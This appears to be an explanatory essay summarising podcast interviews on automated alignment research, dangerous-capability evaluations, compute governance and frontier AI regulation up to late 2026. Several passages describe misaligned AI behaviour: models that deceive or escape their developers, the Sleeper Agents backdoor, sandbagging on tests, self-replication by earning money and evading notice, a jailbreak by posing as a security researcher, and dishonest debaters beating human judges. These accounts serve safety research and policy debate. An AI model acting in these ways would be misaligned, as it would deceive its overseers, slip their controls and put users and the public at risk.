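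Wiblin also asked how Leike would know the plan was working if a deceptive model looks the same as an honest one. Leike agreed this was a central problem, and worried about it more than about making models better aligned. He thought nobody would want to release a system they knew would try to take over the world, so most of the danger comes from not knowing whether it would. He planned to keep people closely involved at each step, publish the results and persuade outside experts, because "it's so easy to convince yourself that you did a good job".

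The plan might also come too late, because a model might learn to escape from its developer's computers before it became useful for alignment research. Leike was fairly optimistic that the useful abilities would come first. If takeoff were as fast as Davidson expected, automated research was the best plan he knew of, because human researchers would be too slow to keep up with AI.

Leike chose four years as an ambitious deadline that the team might meet, not as a forecast of when AGI would arrive. If the team failed, he said, it would have to be honest, show everything it had tried and argue that "we should all chill out". The AI companies would then need to slow down together and put more into alignment. He noted that OpenAI's nonprofit board could refuse to release a model, but he had no way to make the other companies stop.

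### Two figures people get wrong

Wiblin told listeners that OpenAI was giving the project "over 20% of their computational resources". In its announcement, OpenAI promised only 20% of the compute it had secured so far. Leike explained that secured compute meant everything the company could already use or had ordered. If OpenAI's compute had then tripled every year, the pledged amount would have been about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. Leike still called the pledge a large increase in spending on alignment. He added that the compute was for solving the problem, and that other teams might end up using much of it.

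The other figure, often quoted as Leike's estimate, is a 10% to 90% chance of a very bad outcome from AI. When Wiblin asked him for an estimate, Leike said his answer would depend more on his mood than on the world. Wiblin offered his own guess of more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said that was probably the range he would give too. We can learn little about what he expected from a range that wide. He was clearer about the plan, which he thought was "pretty likely" to work.

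### What became of the project

Leike told Wiblin that the team hoped to publish a paper on generalisation in two or three months. It came out in December 2023 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. Nobody could yet test how people would supervise AI smarter than themselves, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one.

They first trained a model at about the level of GPT-2 on a task, using correct answers. Then they had it label new examples and trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model's score and GPT-4's score with correct answers was closed when GPT-4 learned from the weak model's labels. If the weak model scored 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scored 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the weak model's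 labels scored 75%, it would have closed half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap without any special technique, so it did more than copy its supervisor's mistakes. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers where it disagreed with the supervisor's labels. But the simple method recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. That task was used to train ChatGPT and is the one most like the problem Leike needed to solve. A small model's errors may also be easier to avoid copying than people's, and GPT-4 had no incentive to exploit them.

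The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever, its other leader, left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. He wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Citing several unnamed people familiar with the team, *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The pledge wasn't for the team alone, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it, but Leike's complaint makes it hard to believe that the company kept it.

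Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, which was largely the same plan as before.

### Automated alignment research in 2026

Every major AI company now intends to use AI to work out how to make AI safe, Wiblin writes in his introduction to a later interview with Cotra. Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development by August 2026, so AI can now give the kind of help that Leike couldn't get from GPT-4. But that figure covers all of the company's AI research and doesn't measure how much its alignment methods have improved.

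Shah thinks little special preparation is needed for this. In the second interview, he says that practical alignment research looks much like the research that makes AI more capable, so AI that speeds up one should speed up the other, as long as the company is willing to spend the compute. After what happened at OpenAI, that condition looks like the part of his argument most likely to fail. He also says that a few years earlier, people wanted training data to include plenty of alignment research so that models would be better at helping with it. Many would now rather leave it out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to get around the safeguards.

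Irving thinks the companies' plans could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that they will. He describes the plans as a mix of training models to have a good character, using AI to help supervise AI, and monitoring. All the evidence comes from models still below human level in important ways, and he expects a sharp change once they are above it. His experience with Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot, made him wary of assuming that good behaviour carries over. The team had trained it not to say racist things when answering factual questions, but after they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

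He also has a more specific objection to scalable oversight. One proposal is to have two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge, hoping the honest side will win. When researchers at OpenAI tried this with people debating physics problems, a dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong. Irving says there is still no good solution. If he's right, Leike's rule that evaluating is easier than generating fails for some arguments, even with an expert helping the judge. AI debaters in 2026 couldn't reason coherently for more than a few exchanges, so they weren't good enough to show whether they would have the same problem.

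Irving is open to automating the research. According to Reed's summary of the interview, Resolution plans to rely heavily on AI for mathematical work on alignment, where models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Checking a proof is easier than producing one, although a proof applies to the real system only to the extent that its assumptions do.

He expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 or 20. Leike's original deadline, July 2027, is sooner. Leike had said he would count the problem as solved when the scientific community agreed that it was. In mid-2026, Irving was still saying that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale.

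## What did the guests want companies and governments to do?

In Wiblin and Harris's transcript of his interview, Karnofsky gives a playbook with four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring to stop dangerous AI, a successful AI company that is also careful, and information security to stop anyone from stealing the most powerful models. He thought a little more of any of them would slightly improve the odds of a good outcome. The guests who worked on policy mostly added detail on standards, the part he considered least developed.

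### Why aligned AI would still be dangerous

Karnofsky had often heard the view that misaligned AI would kill everyone and that aligned AI would solve the problem. He doubted that misaligned AI was certain to kill everyone, because an AI spreading through the galaxy would give up very little by sparing one planet. He still ranked misalignment as the biggest single risk.

He disagreed much more strongly with the idea that alignment would be enough. If AI does exactly what its users want, the outcome depends heavily on who those users are. With progress as fast as he expected, whoever was ahead, or least cautious, could end up with enormous power. That might be a head of state with terrible values, and he saw no reason to think power would make such a person kinder. People might also mistreat AI minds that had feelings, or build minds that held fixed beliefs and tried to reshape the world to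 fit them. He said he would still work on AI full time even if he knew that all of it would be aligned.

Tests and security also help against these dangers, because a dictator or terrorist can misuse any capable model they get hold of. Relying on a careful company is a more awkward answer, because it would give a lot of power to a few unelected people.

### Research and a careful company

Within alignment research, Karnofsky most wanted people to deliberately create the problems they feared, in AI too weak to do any harm. He compared this to giving mice cancer to study cures. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, have since done this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior.

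A careful company at the front of the field could pay for safety research on the best models and influence how governments regulate AI. Karnofsky thought having such a company in front would matter even more later. The first company with very powerful AI could use a lead of a few months to make the next systems safe or to race further ahead.

He acknowledged that a company chasing profit and speed uses up talent and money that could have done some good, and leaves everyone else less time to work out what is going on. He didn't want listeners to conclude that they should start an AI company. Wiblin added that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had supporters who wanted it to lead, so the supporters' combined efforts might speed everything up without helping the safest company. Karnofsky replied that people's judgments probably have some connection with the truth, so if 60% of them join one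 company, 30% another and 10% a third, that is probably still a good thing. His reply addresses which company leads, but not the lost time.

Before making this case, Karnofsky reminded listeners that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario runs the company. He said they shouldn't trust any recommendation from him about which company to join. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and has worked on its safety policy.

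### Tests for dangerous abilities

Standards need tests, such as dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could do serious harm if it tried or if someone asked it to, for example by designing a bioweapon. Karnofsky distinguished these evaluations from tests of whether a model does what its designers want.

His main example was whether a model could spread by itself. It would have to earn money, rent space on a server, install a copy of itself there and avoid notice. It wouldn't need to break into anything, since it could earn the money from odd jobs online or ordinary phishing scams. Anderljung said that testers describe the model's situation to it, give it the goal of copying itself to another server and ask for a plan. They may have it criticise the plan before asking it to carry out the steps one at a time, with a person in between to prevent real harm. ARC Evals,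 the group that became METR, ran a test of this kind on GPT-4 and found that, as far as it could tell, the model couldn't spread. The group hadn't yet given the model extra training for the task, and Karnofsky, who was advising the group, thought that could make a big difference.

He worried most about abilities that make other tests unreliable. For example, 10,000 copies of a model working together might design a weapon that one copy couldn't. A model might also "sandbag", or pretend to be unable to do something. Karnofsky guessed that models would become visibly dangerous before they could sandbag reliably. He suggested testing a series of larger and larger models, because a model that had started to hide its abilities would probably show up as a kink in the trend. Anderljung pointed out that even when a model isn't sandbagging, failing a test proves little, because testers may not have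 found the right way to ask.

Under the standards Karnofsky had in mind, a company whose model showed early signs of danger would not train a bigger one until it could show doing so was safe. Companies would then have a commercial reason to get good at safety, as drug companies have become good at satisfying the FDA. His biggest worry was that the rules would slow down careful companies while careless ones raced ahead. As one remedy, he suggested letting a company proceed if it could show that a rival was about to do the same. Wiblin objected that the craziest company would then set the pace for everyone, and Karnofsky agreed that this was a real concern.

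He also concluded that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules, so companies might have to begin by publishing their own plans for what they would test and when they would stop. Anthropic published such a plan in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Meta, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such plans.

The plans have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. One reason was the worry Karnofsky had raised, that only the careful companies would slow down. According to *TIME*, the new policy commits Anthropic to delay only if it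 believes it is leading the AI race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

### Keeping the models from thieves

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model without paying to train it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Wiblin suggested that even if a theft cost $1 billion, a government would find that cheap. Karnofsky answered that difficult operations often fail, and that a few months' delay could matter a great deal when AI was improving so fast. He warned that a company can't add security at the last minute, and that good people were extremely hard to hire: one security professional laughed at him when he asked for help finding candidates.

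Thieves have less to gain from stealing model weights when companies give their weights away. Anderljung estimated in 2023 that freely downloadable models were about two years behind the best models, and guessed that the gap might grow a little. By late 2026, the best downloadable models, which were Chinese, were only months behind.

Suleyman wanted limits on releasing open models. He said that the release of Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, hadn't materially increased the risk of catastrophe. But he worried that models hundreds or thousands of times larger could give small groups the power of a state. He admitted a conflict of interest, because his own company had raised over $1 billion and would benefit if others couldn't share their models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration instead encouraged companies to release open models.

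### Licences for the most capable models

Anderljung had just published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) with 25 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and the paper suggests identifying them partly by whether their training takes more than 10^26 operations.

Anderljung gave three reasons for regulating these models before anyone uses them. Developers can't predict what a model will be able to do, and people keep finding new abilities after its release. For example, it took a while for anyone to notice that models solve many more problems if told to reason step by step. Developers also can't reliably stop a model from using a dangerous ability, since users find ways around the safeguards. One of his colleagues got GPT-4 to write a deceptive email aimed at a particular politician by telling it he was a security researcher.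 Finally, nobody can take a model back once it has spread.

The scheme starts with safety standards, which experts would write and keep updating. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders check the assessment, use the results to decide whether to release the model, and keep monitoring it afterwards. They would also report to the government on what they were building. A regulator could enforce all this by punishing companies that broke the rules or by requiring licences. Anderljung preferred licences, though some of his co-authors were less sure. He wanted one licence for being a frontier developer, another for releasing each model, and probably a third for training it.

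He accepted that this sounds extreme for software, but it is normal for a new aeroplane, and he thought releasing one of these models was a bigger decision than putting a new plane into service. Karnofsky also liked licences for large training runs, because a government could begin by asking companies only to register and add tests once good ones existed. He would have included minimum security requirements. But he was pessimistic about legislation in the short run and advised people not to count on it.

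### Chips as a point of control

A licence is useful only if the government can find people who are operating without one. In Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), Heim proposes doing this by monitoring chips. He compares them with the other two things needed to build a model, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy those, but a chip is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one person is using all of it. Officials can also count chips and work out the largest model that their owner could have trained.

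The supply chain makes control easier still. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactured about 90% of those chips. Heim was thinking of someone who wants 5,000 specialised chips for six months, not people with home computers or phones. He estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were training models at even a fifth of that scale. Most rent their chips from cloud companies, which bill by the chip and the hour and could ask large customers for a licence. But the cloud companies don't see what a customer is computing, so they can't tell whether it is training one big model or ten small ones.

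Better algorithms gradually undermine this approach, because they let people train the same model with fewer chips. Wiblin asked when someone could train a model like GPT-4 for $100,000, a thousandth of its reported cost. Heim assumed that algorithms would halve the compute needed every year and that chips would halve in price every two years. Together, these give one and a half halvings a year, so a thousandfold drop, which is about ten halvings, would take nearly seven years. Heim said seven or eight, but doubted it would happen so soon, because ideas might get harder to find, companies had begun to keep their algorithms secret, and his figure for algorithms came from research on image recognition.

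So far, training costs have fallen faster than Heim's rates imply. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model at least as good as the original GPT-4, and put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million. Heim thought GPT-4's final run might have cost less than half of the $100 million total. If it cost $50 million, the price fell ninefold in 21 months, while his rates imply about sixfold. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it doesn't support his reasons for expecting a slower fall.

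Heim saw control of chips as a way to gain time. The largest developers would keep their lead, and governments could use the best models to defend against people misusing weaker ones. Wiblin pointed out that humans might be too slow to take part in a contest between AI models, or even to follow it.

DeepSeek's chips also illustrate a flaw that Heim had found in the American export controls. The rules of October 2022 blocked the export to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the data rate to 400 and kept selling to China. Heim thought this would make training only 10% to 30% less efficient, and wanted a rule with a larger effect. The United States extended the controls to such chips in October 2023, but DeepSeek trained V3 on them.

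The US government has since loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. He did not allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips. Suleyman had predicted in 2023 that China would be refused that generation.

### What Washington would accept

Klein had covered Congress for years and judged each idea by whether it could pass. He told Wiblin that licences make sense if AI is a weapon but look terrible if it is a consumer product. Google and Microsoft have the lawyers to get through a licensing process, so members of Congress would fear creating a monopoly. He also doubted that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them, and feared that companies would use a passed audit as proof of safety.

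Klein preferred to make developers responsible for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen. The maker of a microwave is liable if it explodes when a child presses all the buttons, but not if someone hits a person with it. A company that expected to defend its testing in court would test more thoroughly. He also wanted the government to fund safety research and hire several hundred AI experts. He expected Congress to act only after something had gone wrong, and then to adopt whatever ideas were already available from people its members trusted. He was struck that friends who feared extinction often couldn't name the politicians working on AI.

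Suleyman had spent two years helping to set up an ethics board with nine independent members to provide outside oversight at Google. It collapsed within about a week of its announcement, after a campaign against one member over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. By October 2023, he was calling for "strong governments and proactive intervention" in an interview carried by KALW (2023).

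Governments have since tried several of these ideas:

| Measure | What it asks of developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Report training runs above 10^26 operations and share safety test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Write safety plans, hire auditors and face lawsuits over disasters | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
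| EU AI Act, 2024 | Test models, reduce major risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Much the same as SB 53 | The governor signed it |

Europe has come closest to Anderljung's scheme. Its strictest duties are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of his threshold. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but developers don't need permission in advance. California's law is closer to Karnofsky's first step, because each company writes its own plan and the state enforces it. California and New York also acted without the disaster that Klein thought Congress would need. In December 2025,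 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks people don't know enough about the technology to govern it yet, according to Wiblin's summary of a December 2025 interview. He would rather regulate companies than regulate models above a compute threshold. SB 53 does some of both, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

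### Whether to slow down

Shah broadly favoured the whole world slowing AI development, if someone could enforce it, but he was less sure that any one company should slow down. In Wiblin and Harris's *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), he also gave the best argument he knew against the March 2023 pause letter.

Safety researchers learn more from better models, which give better criticism of other models' work, for instance, and make more realistic examples of misalignment to study. During a pause on training, chips would keep improving, researchers would keep finding better algorithms and investors would still be willing to spend. AGI might then arrive as soon as it would have without the pause, leaving researchers less time with the models that came just before it, though Shah said only that this was plausible. The argument applies only to a pause in training, so it doesn't conflict with his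 support for a worldwide slowdown, which could also cover chips and algorithms.

Klein thought telling companies to slow down was bad politics. He would instead have required them to meet a standard before releasing a model, such as being able to explain how it reaches decisions. This would have slowed them down because they didn't know how to explain that.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes a law that borrows from several of these ideas. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside them, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This partly answers Shah's objection, because researchers would already have the stronger model to study during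 the delay.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its rivals haven't stopped, so Shah's argument implies a small effect.

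David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Klein had expected licences to meet the same objection. Anthropic could afford the evaluators more easily than a new rival could. But the rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, and the waiting period would hurt whichever company was ahead the most. Amodei's law was still a proposal in early December 2026.
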